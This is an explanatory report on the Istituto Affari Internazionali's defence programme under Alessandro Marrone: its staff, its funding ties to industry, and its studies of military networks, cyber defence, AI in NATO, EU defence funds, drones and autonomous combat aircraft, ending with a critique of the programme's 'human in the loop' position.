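# The Defence Programme of the Istituto Affari Internazionali under Alessandro Marrone and its research on military technology

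## What is the programme, who works in it and who pays for it?

The Istituto Affari Internazionali (IAI) is a think tank in Rome that studies international politics and promotes European integration. Altiero Spinelli, the Italian campaigner for a federal Europe, founded it in 1965. IAI describes itself as private, independent and non-profit, and works regularly with Italian ministries, the Italian parliament, the European Commission and NATO. It has 22 permanent employees, according to its compliance report for 2025, the *Relazione Annuale del Responsabile della prevenzione della corruzione e della trasparenza*. On 4 May 2026 IAI announced Marco Simoni as its new director, after Nathalie Tocci had served the maximum three terms.

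IAI has published on defence since the mid-1960s. From 1996 to 2017 it did this work under the name *Security and Defence Programme*, and much of it was done for the state. Researchers wrote notes for ministries, briefed members of the parliamentary defence and foreign affairs committees, and collected basic data on Italian arms companies. Under Alessandro Marrone, who has led the team since January 2018, the programme was first called "Defence" and is now called "Defence, security and space". The name changed between April 2022, when Marrone's CV still used "Defence", and November 2025, when two colleagues used the longer name in their profiles. Marrone's own CV of that month still used the shorter one.

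IAI's *Defence, security and space*, the programme's page from 2025, divides the team's subject into three aspects. The political and institutional aspect covers policies, rules and governance, such as EU schemes for the arms industry or NATO's strategic posture. The operational aspect covers what armed forces and civilian agencies do on land, at sea, underwater, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. The technological and industrial aspect covers military and dual-use technology and the companies that sell it. A single project can fall under all three. For example, the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP), in which Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom are building a sixth-generation combat aircraft system, involves a treaty relationship, a future weapon and a large amount of factory work.

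The programme's geographic focus follows the traditional "three circles" of Italian foreign policy. The first is Europe, which includes the EU, the European Space Agency (ESA) and smaller groupings of states. The second is transatlantic and covers NATO and relations with the United States. The third is the "enlarged Mediterranean", an Italian concept for a wide region whose security, trade, energy and population movements affect one another. The Arctic and the Indo-Pacific have recently become more important to the programme, which still studies every region in relation to Italian policy.

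### Marrone and the team

Marrone joined IAI in April 2007, straight after finishing a degree in international relations at LUISS university in Rome, and worked there as a researcher for almost eleven years before taking over the programme. In those years he coordinated groups of think tanks and universities working for the European Defence Agency (EDA), the EU body that helps member states develop military capabilities together, and ran IAI's projects with NATO agencies. He completed a doctorate in European history in 2016. In a CV dated 9 November 2025 on the Italian Ministry of Defence's website, Marrone writes that as head of the programme he is responsible for staff, budget, strategy and relations with funders, partners and the media, and that he still does research on the more important projects. He also directs *Documenti IAI*, the series in which most of the programme's longer studies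 appear.

Marrone's outside posts are mostly with military institutions. He taught military policy at ISSMI, the Defence Ministry's joint staff college, from July 2018 to July 2023, according to his 2025 CV, although IAI's profile *Alessandro Marrone* still lists him as a lecturer there. He sits on the academic advisory board of the NATO Defense College and has supervised its officers' theses since September 2021. Since 2016 he has also been scientific adviser to the ARES Group, a research network on the European arms industry, based at the Paris institute IRIS.

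The team grew from five full-time researchers in April 2022 to seven in November 2025, with three scientific advisers at both dates. Marrone gave the 2022 figures in an earlier CV on the Italian Ministry of Defence's site. The programme's page lists nine researchers and four advisers, but the nine include Marrone and may not all be full-time. The newer names on IAI's topic page *Defence*, as it stood in November 2026, are Valentina Chabert, a research fellow for space and defence, and Enrico Credendino, a senior non-resident fellow.

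Elio Calcagno covers the widest range of subjects among the researchers who write about technology. In a November 2025 profile, Calcagno (2025) names the naval and air domains as a particular interest and lists work on artillery, sixth-generation fighters and cyber threats to space infrastructure. Karolina Muti, who was already on the team under the old Security and Defence Programme, is first author of a 2025 paper on the EU Space Act, a proposed European law on space activities. Andrea Grillo also works on space and is first author of the September 2026 paper on AI in Italian defence. Nicolò Murgia, a junior researcher, has written on aircraft engines, EU arms funding and the protection of infrastructure from drones.

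Michele Nones, born in 1950, directed the programme until 2015 and is now IAI's vice-president. He has co-written many of its recent technology papers, including those on GCAP, propulsion, the underwater environment, the Space Act and AI. Federica Di Camillo, IAI's deputy director, covers dual-use technology and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, according to IAI's *Federica Di Camillo*. Gaia Ravazzolo came from the trade monthly *Airpress*, according to her profile on the Italian Ministry of Defence's site (2025).

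Ester Sabatino, a former member, contributed to the programme's early work on new technology. In 2021 she wrote a commentary on disruptive technologies with Marrone, and that September IAI published a study of Italian cyber defence that it credits to Marrone, Sabatino and Ottavia Credi. She probably left around February 2022. IAI gives no date, but its page *Ester Sabatino* has a biography in the past tense, lists no later IAI study, and ends with a journal article from that month. Her next known post was as a research associate at the European office of the International Institute for Strategic Studies in Berlin, according to her contributor page at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, also titled *Ester Sabatino*.

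Marrone, Calcagno, Ravazzolo and Sabatino list degrees in history, politics, international relations and strategic studies, but none in engineering or computer science. Much of the technical knowledge in the programme's studies therefore presumably comes from companies and from serving and retired officers outside the programme, which makes it more important to know who pays for the work.

### How a study comes about

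A study usually begins with a commission or a grant. IAI's *Piano triennale per la prevenzione della corruzione, trasparenza e integrità*, its anti-corruption plan for 2025–2027, describes the steps. Staff approach the funder, then negotiate and settle the contract. They discuss the project's outline and contents with what the plan calls the technical and political environment. Then they write the technical documents, manage the work and account for the money. Outsiders can therefore influence what a study covers before the research begins, and IAI marks these contacts as sensitive.

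Foreign Ministry grants follow the most formal process. The ministry publishes a call, its departments assess the bids and a committee scores them. The Italian Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) awarded IAI five grants of its own, worth 100,000 euros in all, and a share in a joint project with other institutes. Of the 100,000 euros, 20,000 went to a study of European defence and 10,000 to one on Italy's strategic communication, which are small sums for months of research. The ministry pays only if the work is done and the accounts are in order. One resulting paper, *The European Defence Industry Programme* by Murgia and Marrone (2026), carries the ministry's name. It is a seven-page brief on a new EU scheme for joint arms production and procurement.

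Outside authors sometimes join the team, as Sergio Marchisio did for the Space Act paper. Publication often comes with an event. IAI presented its study of aircraft propulsion at its offices in Rome, and researchers presented a study of five space powers at a closed-door workshop.

The programme has many other clients. IAI's list of Marrone's projects includes a four-year EDA contract for analysis of Europe's arms industry, a communication project funded by NATO's Public Diplomacy Division, and a study for the Italian Space Agency. ESA has commissioned work on how defence needs shape demand for satellite observation of the Earth. IAI also joins industrial consortia under the European Defence Fund (EDF), the EU fund for joint defence research and development. In one of them, major shipbuilders are developing a European patrol corvette. IAI also belonged to the consortium, led by the consultancy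 PwC, that carried out the fund's interim evaluation, so it has helped to judge a scheme in which it takes part. Murgia and Marrone nonetheless cited the EDF as a "negative example" of money spread over too many small projects.

The institute as a whole also receives funding from individual and corporate members, foundations and a standing Foreign Ministry grant, according to *Istituto Affari Internazionali*, a summary by its German partner Das Progressive Zentrum.

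### Company money and independence

Defence companies pay too. In an earlier biography on the site of the Italian Ministry of Defence, Marrone's research clients include the aerospace and defence industry alongside the EDA and NATO. The fullest account of specific payments comes from a critic, Transparency International's *Defence Industry Influence in Italy* (2021), in which the anti-corruption organisation looked at the routes by which arms companies might sway Italian policy. Its examples include these:

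| Subject of the IAI study | Company that contributed | The company's interest |
|---|---|---|
| F-35 fighter (2008) | Alenia Aeronautica, now part of Leonardo | Main Italian firm in F-35 production |
| Italy's combat aircraft (2014) | Lockheed Martin | Maker of the F-35 |
| Drones for European security (2016) | Leonardo | Drone producer |
| Sixth-generation fighters (2019) | Leonardo | Its UK arm was in the Tempest project |
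| Battle tanks (2020) | Leonardo | Builds Italy's tanks in a joint venture |
| Access to space | Avio | Maker of the Vega launcher |

In every row the company had a commercial interest in the subject. The most awkward case is the 2019 study, which argued that Italy should join Tempest, the British-led fighter project. Leonardo, Italy's largest defence company, was paying for the research, and its British subsidiary was already in the project. Six months later, Italy announced that it would join. Transparency International also found that Leonardo's money had sustained the programme when public funding fell short. It cited *The Istituto Affari Internazionali as non-state actor for Italy's foreign policy?* (Darnis and De Simone, 2017), which is based on IAI's own archives and interviews. Transparency International credits that study to Darnis and Marrone.

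The criticism also concerns the programme's people, who give it close ties to both the main buyer of Italian weapons and their main seller. Nones had advised a defence minister, Roberta Pinotti, on European affairs. IAI's steering committee included former ministers and figures from industry, among them Guido Crosetto, then president of the arms makers' association AIAD. The programme's advisers include Vincenzo Camporini, a former chief of the defence staff, and the retired army generals Salvatore Farina and Pietro Serino. Marrone teaches at ISSMI.

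Transparency International set out to find weak points in the system, not to measure influence, and it wrote that nothing suggested the company-funded studies had reached improper findings. It also credited IAI with declaring such contributions. Leonardo was less transparent, since its 2017 sustainability report named IAI among the think tanks it supported without saying how much each received. Some of this information is out of date, because IAI adopted a new statute in October 2024 and then renewed several of its governing bodies.

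IAI has had a code of conduct since 2011, updated in 2019 and 2024. Staff must disclose conflicts of interest and step aside where they have one. The anti-corruption plan lists relations with funders as an area of risk but rates every risk as low, and the compliance report for 2025 records no violations. The brief by Murgia and Marrone carries a disclaimer that its views are theirs alone and not necessarily those of the Foreign Ministry.

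These rules answer only part of the criticism. The plan deals with abuse of office for private gain that could lead to a criminal case. A sponsor who picks a study's subject, or an author who hopes for the next contract, breaks none of its provisions. Nones, the officer who enforces the plan and signs the annual report, also co-writes many of the technology studies. IAI had to adopt the plan because the Foreign Ministry lists it among private bodies under public control, which is hard to reconcile with the description "private, independent". Declared funding at least lets readers check each recommendation against the interests of whoever paid, which is worth doing for every study of a weapons programme.

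### What the programme publishes

Much of the programme's output is about technology, mostly hardware. Three papers from 2025 in IAI's *Documenti* series are typical. Calcagno and Nones wrote about the underwater environment as a source of innovation (17 pages). Murgia, Marrone and Nones covered new forms of aircraft propulsion, including their relevance to sustainability and national security (15 pages). Muti, Grillo, Marchisio and Nones gave an Italian view of the EU Space Act (12 pages). The same research can reach several audiences. IAI also lists an article on future fighters as small power stations, which Marrone and Murgia published in *Airpress* two months after the propulsion paper.

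AI is a small part of the programme's work. The programme's page lists "big data and artificial intelligence" as one of 23 recent subjects. In November 2026, IAI's *Publications* list on defence had eleven titles, and the only one to mention AI was the September 2026 paper by Grillo, Marrone and Nones. Programme members wrote or edited six of the eleven, including that paper. The other five are entirely by authors outside the programme, on subjects such as Russian military recruitment and Nordic security, and one of them is an article in IAI's academic journal.

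However, a count of recent titles is a rough measure. It misses older work, such as a 2021 volume with NATO on big data and AI, and studies that discuss autonomous machines without mentioning autonomy in the title, such as the 2023 study of combat drones.

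## How did digitalisation and AI enter its research?

The programme came to AI through its work on military networks, above all on Forza NEC, a project the Italian Ministry of Defence launched in January 2007 to connect the army's soldiers, vehicles and headquarters. NEC stands for "network enabled capability", which NATO members had promised at their 2002 Prague summit to acquire. Nones and Marrone analysed the project in *La trasformazione delle Forze Armate* (November 2011) and compared it with similar ones in France and Britain. An English edition, *The Transformation of the Armed Forces*, followed in October 2012.

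### Connecting the army

A military network of this kind links sensors, decision-makers and what Nones and Marrone call "actuators". A sensor, human or mechanical, detects something, a decision-maker chooses a response, and an actuator, usually a weapon or a soldier, carries it out. If a drone finds an enemy vehicle, for example, its position appears at once on screens at headquarters and in nearby tanks, and an officer can order the best-placed tank to fire. Because every unit has the same information, a smaller force should be able to cover a wider area and react faster.

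The army was harder to connect than the other services. The navy had dozens of ships and the air force hundreds of aircraft, but the army had to link tens of thousands of people on foot, who would need their own radios and computers and the power to run them. Italy could not afford to replace all its equipment, so it planned to fit existing vehicles with digital systems and to work in three stages, or "spirals", up to 2031. The first stage would produce one digital brigade, a digital amphibious force and half of the digital support units. A tank regiment at Altamura, in southern Italy, would test the equipment before the army bought it in large numbers.

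Nones and Marrone preferred this gradual method to the American one. The US Army had tried to build a new networked force from the top down through its Future Combat System. It gave this up because of the cost and because the project would have split the army into first-class and second-class units.

Nones and Marrone put the full cost of Italy's own project at 22 billion euros over 25 years, including about 9.5 billion for the first stage, from 2007 to 2018. The two blocks of funding they list, for 2010 to 2016, come to 800 million, or about 8 per cent of the cost of the first stage. They called regular funding essential, since a delay in one part would hold up the others. Unless other equipment budgets covered most of the difference, the army had little chance of finishing the first stage on time.

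They warned mainly against "technological hubris", meaning too much faith in what technology can do in war. Software can give officers a clearer picture and carry out their orders faster, but they wrote that it "cannot replace the decision of officers and commanders". An enemy can get round a technical advantage with unconventional tactics, and poor training or logistics can waste it. The newest equipment is also not always worth its price, and an army might do better to keep version 2.0 of a system for another year and then go straight to 4.0.

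Nones and Marrone were less critical of the industrial side. The ministry had made one company, Selex Sistemi Integrati, responsible for fitting the parts together and coordinating the other suppliers. In a study that Selex supported, they described close relations between the army and industry as the project's real strength. In 2016, Marrone, Nones and Ungaro extended the comparison to five countries in *Technological Innovation and Defence*. Selex ES sponsored that research, according to IAI's *The Armed Forces in the age of Information Communication Technology (ICT)*.

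### Defending the networks

Armed forces that depend on networks also have to protect them. IAI's *Cyber Defence in NATO Countries* (2021), which the programme first wrote for the Italian Senate, compares how five allies do this. The United States, the United Kingdom and France pursue an active defence, which can include acting against an attacker's systems, while Germany and Spain prefer a more defensive approach. NATO had recognised cyberspace as a domain of military operations in 2016, but its main members still had no common policy.

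In *Italy and Cyber Defence*, Marrone, Sabatino and Credi (2021) then looked at Italy and welcomed two institutions the country had just created. The Network Operations Command, dating from 2020, runs the armed forces' networks and conducts cyber operations under one chain of command. The National Cybersecurity Agency, created by decree in June 2021, answers to the prime minister and had 529 million euros to spend up to 2027.

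They mainly criticised the law. Italian forces could not carry out strictly offensive cyber operations unless there was an explicit attack, and it was unclear how far they could go in secretly collecting data from an opponent's network. Legal obstacles might also keep Italy from taking a full part in a collective NATO response to a cyberattack.

Marrone and colleagues wanted Italy to adopt "advanced defence", a continuous mix of defensive and offensive action. They argued that breaking into a network costs less than protecting it, so even the best defences will not hold for long against a large state-backed attack. The threat of retaliation does not solve the problem either, because a victim can seldom prove who was responsible. They concluded that the remaining option was to wear attackers down before they strike.

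The difficulty of proving who carried out an attack also weakens this proposal, since a country may hit the wrong target. Marrone and colleagues suggest that states could strike hacker groups whose sponsors deny any link with them, so that officially no government would be the target. This would avoid escalation only if the sponsor showed restraint. Several of the study's judgements also rest on anonymous interviews. In August 2022 an Italian decree-law addressed part of the criticism by letting the prime minister authorise the intelligence services to take countermeasures in cyberspace, with the Defence Ministry's cooperation.

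The recommendations for industry include special economic zones for cyber companies and some Italian production of switches and software, to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers. These measures would have benefited Italian technology firms, and one of them, the defence electronics company Elettronica, supported the study.

AI has a small part in it. Marrone wrote that people were still among the most valuable and most vulnerable elements of cyber defence. Software could collect and correlate data, but analysts had to work around the clock to turn it into useful knowledge, and Italian universities produced far too few analysts. This was a fair description of AI in 2021, though current models can do much of that analysis.

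### Big data and AI in NATO

AI was on the programme's agenda by February 2020, when IAI and the NATO Defense College held a closed workshop on military technology up to 2040 that covered AI and autonomous systems, among other topics (IAI 2020). On 17 November, IAI organised a larger online event with the University of Bologna and Allied Command Transformation, the NATO command that works on the Alliance's future needs. The event led to a 100-page volume, *NATO Decision-Making in the Age of Big Data and Artificial Intelligence* (Lucarelli, Marrone and Moro 2021), for which Muti was the researcher.

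Authors from outside the programme wrote most of the volume. Marrone's signed contribution is a four-page introduction written with his co-editors, Sonia Lucarelli and Francesco Moro of the University of Bologna. Some of the most interesting claims come from the unsigned executive summary.

In the introduction, the editors argue that technology used to pass from the armed forces to civilian life, as the early internet did, but that much of it now comes from civilian companies, apart from hypersonic weapons and some space systems. These companies develop products quickly and accept that some will fail, and states no longer decide what they work on. Defence ministries cannot easily take similar risks with public money. The big technology firms had also shown little interest in a regular dialogue with NATO.

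This was a particular problem for Italy. In *Defence Innovation*, Marrone and Gilli (2020) had found that Italian military innovation takes place mainly within large aerospace, naval and land procurement programmes. These programmes tie new technology to a definite military need, but they run for many years, and software can change several times before a ship or vehicle enters service.

The editors also feared a "multi-layer Alliance", in which only some members have the new technologies. Forces with very different equipment would find it harder to fight together. Ideally, the editors wanted the allies to adopt some technologies collectively, but they admitted that this would be hard to fit into NATO's defence planning and common funding. They thought NATO had already missed one chance after the Cold War by failing to involve its members in a debate on how information technology was changing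 defence. NATO had only begun work in 2019 on emerging disruptive technologies (EDT), the NATO and EU label for technologies such as AI and autonomous systems.

According to the executive summary, advanced digitalisation seems in practice to pull decisions towards the top, and lower ranks then feel less responsible and gradually lose practice in making decisions. In theory, the better information that comes from large amounts of data should let junior officers decide more for themselves, much as Nones and Marrone had hoped that a shared picture would help every unit. The shift towards the top seems plausible, since a general who can watch a patrol live on a screen will be tempted to direct it. If the connection then fails, the patrol's leader has to make decisions with little experience of doing so.

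The summary contains no measurements to support this, and its wording is tentative. It recommends spreading ownership of data across the organisation, giving each branch its own tools and looking for early failures. George Christou of the University of Warwick, who wrote the first chapter, takes a similar position, reporting that successful companies set common data rules centrally but leave ownership with individual units. They also employ "translators", who explain analysts' results to everyone else. Much of this evidence comes from consultancies such as McKinsey and Deloitte, which sell advice on the subject. Methods that raise a company's profits also may not suit a headquarters under attack.

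According to the summary, AI is unlikely to take decisions for the North Atlantic Council, NATO's main political body, or for its Nuclear Planning Group in the near future. NATO works by consensus and would have to adopt the technology step by step. The summary suggests that NATO set standards so that national systems can work together, and that it create an "AI champion" to help members understand, adopt and integrate AI. The champion would begin with small projects to show that a system works, and then help with training. The summary also raises the question of whether NATO could provide cloud computing to its members, as it already provides airspace management.

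NATO soon acted on some of these subjects. In October 2021 its defence ministers adopted the Alliance's first AI strategy, with six principles of responsible use, including lawfulness, accountability and traceability. These principles are general, and making national systems compatible requires much more detailed technical standards. By August 2023 NATO had also launched DIANA, an accelerator for technology companies, and the NATO Innovation Fund. CSDS (2023), a research centre in Brussels, counts both among NATO's important initiatives on new technology. The fund has one billion euros of venture capital, so it can take risks that the editors thought ministries could not take.

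Both bodies do more to support companies than to help armies use what the companies make, so neither is quite the "AI champion" described in the summary. The risk of a divided Alliance also remains, and only some of the allies pay into the fund. NATO came closer to the idea of shared tools in 2025, when it bought Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled command system, from the American company Palantir for its own operational command. The purchase gave the command a common system but made it reliant on a private American supplier.

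### Disruptive technologies and EU money

Sabatino and Marrone turned to the European Union in *Emerging Disruptive Technologies*, a commentary published in June 2021, three months after the NATO volume. They ask whether these technologies could be the "Achilles' heel" of strategic autonomy, the EU's ability to act in security and defence without depending on others. They argue that a country's technology limits the missions it can carry out, and that EU members invest too little in new technology and buy too much of it abroad. As a result, they argue, the gap with the United States and China could become too wide to close. They give no figures for this gap and mention AI only once, in a list of examples.

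They do give figures for the EDF, which had 7.95 billion euros for 2021–2027, with 2.65 billion for research and 5.3 billion to help pay for developing equipment. The fund's rules reserved 4 to 8 per cent of the total for disruptive technologies, or 318 to 636 million euros. That is roughly 45 to 91 million a year for AI, quantum technology and all other disruptive technologies, shared among companies and laboratories in 27 countries. Even 636 million euros is less than 7 per cent of what Nones and Marrone expected the first stage of Forza NEC to cost.

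Such small sums could matter only if governments agreed on what to buy with them, and Sabatino and Marrone saw a risk that they would not. A committee with a representative from each member state had to approve the fund's yearly plans, and the states might favour different technologies. The European Commission was preparing a technology roadmap, but it was due in October 2021, too late for the fund's first plan.

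Their hopes rested on the Strategic Compass, a plan for EU security and defence that governments were to finish in the first half of 2022. Sabatino and Marrone set it three challenges:

- to attach deadlines to its recommendations;
- to get its results into each country's own defence planning;
- to make full use of schemes that already existed, such as the EDF and Permanent Structured Cooperation (PESCO), under which groups of member states develop military capabilities together.

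The Compass met the first challenge. EU governments approved it in March 2022, a month after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and set target dates for many of its actions, such as creating a rapid deployment force of up to 5,000 troops by 2025. The EDF also initially kept to its rule on disruptive technologies. The Commission reported that more than 5 per cent of the almost 1.2 billion euros in first-year grants went to them. That is about 60 million euros, which is within the range the rules implied but still very little for so many technologies.

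In their February 2026 brief on the European Defence Industry Programme (EDIP), Murgia and Marrone describe the EU's tools as closer to a "patchwork" than a coherent puzzle. Since 2021 the EU had added separate schemes for ammunition production, joint purchases and defence loans. Murgia and Marrone expected each country to go on making its own choices, within targets set by NATO. In 2021 Marrone had helped to present the European Defence Fund (EDF) as a main route to European technology, but five years later he was using it as a warning.

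In the 2021 commentary, Sabatino and Marrone worried that pandemic debt would reduce defence budgets, but the war in Ukraine increased them. Germany raised its defence budget by 30 per cent between 2024 and 2025 alone. Murgia and Marrone write that EDIP and SAFE, an EU loan scheme, bring the total available or proposed for 2026–2034 to 281 billion euros. This comprises 150 billion in SAFE loans, which governments must repay, and 131 billion that the Commission has proposed for both defence and space after 2027. EDIP's own budget for 2026 and 2027 is only 1.5 billion.

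In their view, EDIP could prepare a few large European projects for the years after 2027. They would put most of the money into air and missile defence, against everything from drones to hypersonic missiles, and into at most two other priorities. They note that Leonardo, a past funder of IAI studies, and the missile maker MBDA could both contribute and benefit. The brief does not mention AI, even though modern air defence depends heavily on software to sort and track targets.

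The Commission allocated EDIP's budget on 30 March 2026. About 700 million euros went to the production of anti-drone systems, missiles and munitions, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission unveils work programme and breakdown of funding for EDIP programme*. This spending overlaps with the priority that Murgia and Marrone proposed, but it pays mainly for larger output, while they wanted countries to develop new systems together. Start-ups are to receive 100 million in equity, and 35.3 million will support innovation in European and Ukrainian industry, according to Defence Industry Europe's *European Commission adopts €1.5 billion EDIP programme to boost defence industry*. Together these make up about 9 per cent of the budget.

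The programme has also become more relaxed about dependence on foreign technology. In 2021 Sabatino and Marrone wanted the EU to rely less on outside suppliers. EDIP allows up to 35 per cent of component costs to come from outside the EU and its partner countries, and Murgia and Marrone defend this limit because a complete ban would make equipment much more expensive and slower to arrive. In a May 2026 brief on the European side of NATO, Murgia wrote that Europe could not currently achieve full military and technological autonomy and should build up its strength within the Alliance.

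## What does it argue about drones and autonomous combat aircraft?

The programme first studied drones as a threat to Italy, and later as aircraft that Italy might build. Sabatino and Pettinari (2020), in *The Threats of Dual-use Drones and the Implications for Italy*, examined how attackers could use civilian drones, which are cheap, can fly over fences, and are hard to trace to their operators. The main worry was that a terrorist might arm one and send it at an aircraft, a crowd or critical infrastructure.

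Jamming, the usual defence, blocks the radio signals between a drone and its operator. Sabatino and Pettinari point out that it does not work against a drone that follows a route stored before take-off. Interfering with satellite navigation also fails if the drone calculates its position from camera images and motion sensors. Troops can shoot a drone down on a battlefield, but over a city the wreck could do much of the harm the attacker intended.

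In their conclusions to the full Italian text, *La minaccia dei droni duali e le sfide per l'Italia* (2020), Sabatino and Nones found that Italy had not settled which authority should stop a hostile drone, or how far the law protected an operator who caused damage while stopping one. The army and the air force had also acquired separate counter-drone systems. Sabatino and Nones wanted a national strategy to set how many systems Italy needed, what they should be able to do and who was responsible for using them. They suggested a steering group of the ministries involved.

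They also wanted more automation. Sensors could recognise a dangerous payload only at close range, if at all, which left the operator very little time. A counter-drone system should therefore detect and track drones by itself, with a person in the loop only for the decision to engage.

Leonardo supported the study and had an interest in its subject, since the Royal Air Force had chosen the company as a partner for counter-drone research in September 2019. IAI presented the findings online on 1 December 2020. According to IAI's *Uso dei droni* (2020), the speakers included the army chief, Salvatore Farina, the air force chief, Alberto Rosso, and Marco De Fazio of Leonardo's electronics division. The study they helped to launch recommended getting more counter-drone equipment, which the army and air force were likely to buy and Leonardo was likely to sell. Farina later became one of the programme's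 advisers.

### Why current armed drones are not enough

In December 2023 the programme turned to combat aircraft with *Above and Beyond* (Calcagno and Marrone, 2023), in which eight authors examine what air forces will need against an enemy with modern air defences. *Above and Beyond* argues that they will need uncrewed combat aerial systems (UCAS). It defines a UCAS loosely, as an aircraft that often has at least two of three features: it is hard to detect, it can fly fast, and it can carry a large load of advanced weapons.

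Michelangelo Freyrie, a junior researcher at IAI until September 2023, begins with armed drones already in service. His first example is the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, in which Azerbaijan used 24 Turkish TB-2 drones against Armenia. Azerbaijan also fitted out old An-2 biplanes as cheap decoys. When Armenian air defences fired at a biplane, they revealed their position, and other drones then struck them. The TB-2s went on to destroy artillery and armoured vehicles, and Azerbaijan published the footage.

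Freyrie warns against drawing general lessons from this. Armenia's air defences were unfit for use against drones, and its troops did not spread out or camouflage their vehicles properly. The TB-2 also performed much worse in bad weather.

Ukraine had a similar early success with the TB-2 after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. Within weeks Russia had organised its air defences and jamming, and the slow, low-flying drone became so vulnerable that Ukraine kept it for reconnaissance away from the front. Freyrie concludes that a drone's chances of survival drop dramatically once a capable enemy has spotted it. He puts Ukraine's losses at 10,000 drones of all kinds. The report he cites, by the London defence institute RUSI, gave that figure for a single month, which strengthens his point.

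This part of the study is weakest in its definition of a drone. Freyrie covers only aircraft designed to return, which excludes the one-way attack drones that have since become central to the war. Il Sole 24 Ore, the Italian business daily, reports a Russian claim to have shot down about 22,500 of the 25,000 to 27,000 drones that Ukraine launched in 2025. If so, air defences stopped 83 to 90 per cent of them, much as Freyrie would expect, but 2,500 to 4,500 still got through. The figures are partisan, and another estimate in the same article puts the launches at 18,000 to 22,000.

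One of the main Ukrainian models, the FP-1, costs about 55,000 dollars. The lowest price Calcagno and Marrone give for an American MQ-9 Reaper is 32 million, enough for some 580 FP-1s. Layered air defences are therefore a good reason to stop relying on aircraft like the TB-2 or the Reaper, but not necessarily to replace them with advanced jets. Calcagno and Marrone partly allow for this, since they expect future air forces to resemble a pyramid, with a few crewed fighters at the top, UCAS below them, and large numbers of cheap, expendable drones at the base.

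### From the radio link to machine autonomy

Calcagno's chapter explains that a UCAS would need to be able to keep operating without contact with its operator, as well as being fast and stealthy. An operator controls an uncrewed aircraft mainly through a radio link that requires a clear line of sight. An enemy can jam or hack the link, and the landscape can block it, so the aircraft may lose contact for long periods in heavily defended airspace.

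This requires machine autonomy, the ability to choose actions within set limits without an operator's commands. Most current drones are only automated. They can take off, land and follow a route by a fixed routine, but cannot work out what to do when something unexpected happens.

The other reason is that AI can react much faster than a pilot. This matters most in air-to-air combat, where an aircraft may face several moving threats at once. An autonomous aircraft needs enough onboard computing power to navigate, identify objects and choose tactics, unless a crewed aircraft nearby does some of the processing.

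How much autonomy a UCAS needs depends on its mission. Justin Bronk of RUSI, who wrote the chapter on China and Russia, said that striking a known, fixed target is relatively simple, but hunting a tanker or radar aircraft beyond the range of a live data link is much harder. He thought Russia's shortage of advanced electronics would probably limit its Su-70 to the simpler missions, while China had the industry to build aircraft for both.

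Calcagno expects people to keep an important role even if aircraft become fully autonomous. Humans would set the mission area, the rules of engagement (which govern the use of force) and the aircraft's general stance, sometimes during flight. One officer might then direct several aircraft by giving them objectives.

### Standalone aircraft and adjuncts

A standalone UCAS carries out its own mission, while an adjunct flies and fights alongside a crewed aircraft. The US Air Force calls an adjunct a "collaborative combat aircraft". For example, an adjunct can fly ahead with its sensors on and pass target data to a fighter that keeps its own radar off to stay hidden. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, reports that the US Air Force planned to build at least 1,000 adjuncts and assign two or more to each fighter.

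Pairing the aircraft also has drawbacks. Russia wanted a single Su-57 fighter to coordinate up to four Su-70s. The Su-57 is supersonic but has a fairly short range, while the Su-70 is slower but can fly much further, so a mixed group would be limited to the Su-70's speed and the Su-57's range. Bronk adds that the extra work could overwhelm a lone pilot, and that Russia therefore planned a two-seat Su-57, which it had not developed.

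Europe once had a promising standalone design in nEUROn, a stealthy demonstrator that could fly and release weapons autonomously. Companies from six countries, led by France's Dassault, started building it together in 2006, and it first flew in December 2012. It cost about 400 million euros. Italian companies that later became part of Leonardo worked on its weapon bay and combat capabilities. The partners then turned to drones for fighting insurgents, and nEUROn had no joint successor. Calcagno and Marrone argue that Italy lost a potential leading position because of the lack of a successor and very low national investment.

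Politics also slowed Italy down. It ordered five American Predator drones in 2001, earlier than almost any other country, and received them in 2004. But it did not ask the United States for permission to arm its later MQ-9 drones until 2012, and got it in 2015. The Defence Ministry took another six years to announce 168 million euros to fit the weapons. Calcagno and Marrone blame public fear of "killer robots" and a wider reluctance among Italian politicians to talk frankly about what the armed forces do.

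They propose that Italy return to the field through GCAP, which includes adjuncts as well as a crewed fighter. They argue that this would connect Italian research with an aircraft the air force intends to buy, which nEUROn never did. The proposal suits Leonardo, Italy's lead company in GCAP and a past funder of the programme's work on future fighters. The study also praises the company's Turin laboratory, where pilots practise managing several adjuncts at once, citing Leonardo's website. However, the argument about nEUROn does not depend on Leonardo's claims, because Italy did spend years on demonstrators without ending up with an aircraft.

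### The human in the loop

Marrone and Nones close the study with ten points:

1. Removing the crew frees space and weight, and allows longer flights and sharper manoeuvres.
2. A UCAS is a different kind of aircraft from today's armed drones, and costs more.
3. A UCAS should have a human in the loop.
4. Air forces should prepare for large, high-intensity wars.
5. They should combine a few expensive aircraft with many cheaper ones.
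6. UCAS should serve as adjuncts in a system built around crewed fighters.
7. European countries need common requirements and joint programmes.
8. GCAP is Italy's main route to a UCAS.
9. Experience with the F-35 fighter has prepared Italy's air force for the change.
10. The United States should let the F-35 work with UCAS made elsewhere.

The third point is the hardest to reconcile with the rest of the study. Calcagno's chapter defines a human-in-the-loop weapon as one that needs a person to make critical decisions such as selecting a target and firing, whereas a human *on* the loop only supervises and can step in. Marrone and Nones choose the stricter arrangement and want people to make the "key decisions". Yet they write that the human should be present when planners set the mission's rules, and "not necessarily in its execution as dictated by the tactical scenario".

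By Calcagno's definition, an aircraft that selects and attacks a target with no person involved during the mission does not have a human in the loop. It has no human on the loop either, since nobody is watching. Marrone and Nones still use "human in the loop" for an arrangement that could involve less human control than either term requires.

Their reasons for the label are mainly political. A human in the loop would reassure politicians and the public, since armed drones have been a sensitive issue in Italy, Germany and Britain. It would also let the armed forces keep control of an important decision. Calcagno adds that ethical and legal requirements, more than technical limits, may explain the Western preference for this approach. None of them argues that a person would make better decisions than the machine, which would be a stronger reason to keep a human in the loop.

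The main objection comes from the study's own case for autonomy. A UCAS needs autonomy because an enemy can cut its link, but then nobody can approve an attack. The aircraft must either hold its fire, which lets the enemy prevent attacks by jamming the link, or attack without a human in the loop. Marrone and Nones also write that human control must not become a "bottleneck", but even with a working link, waiting for a pilot's approval in a fast air battle would make it one.

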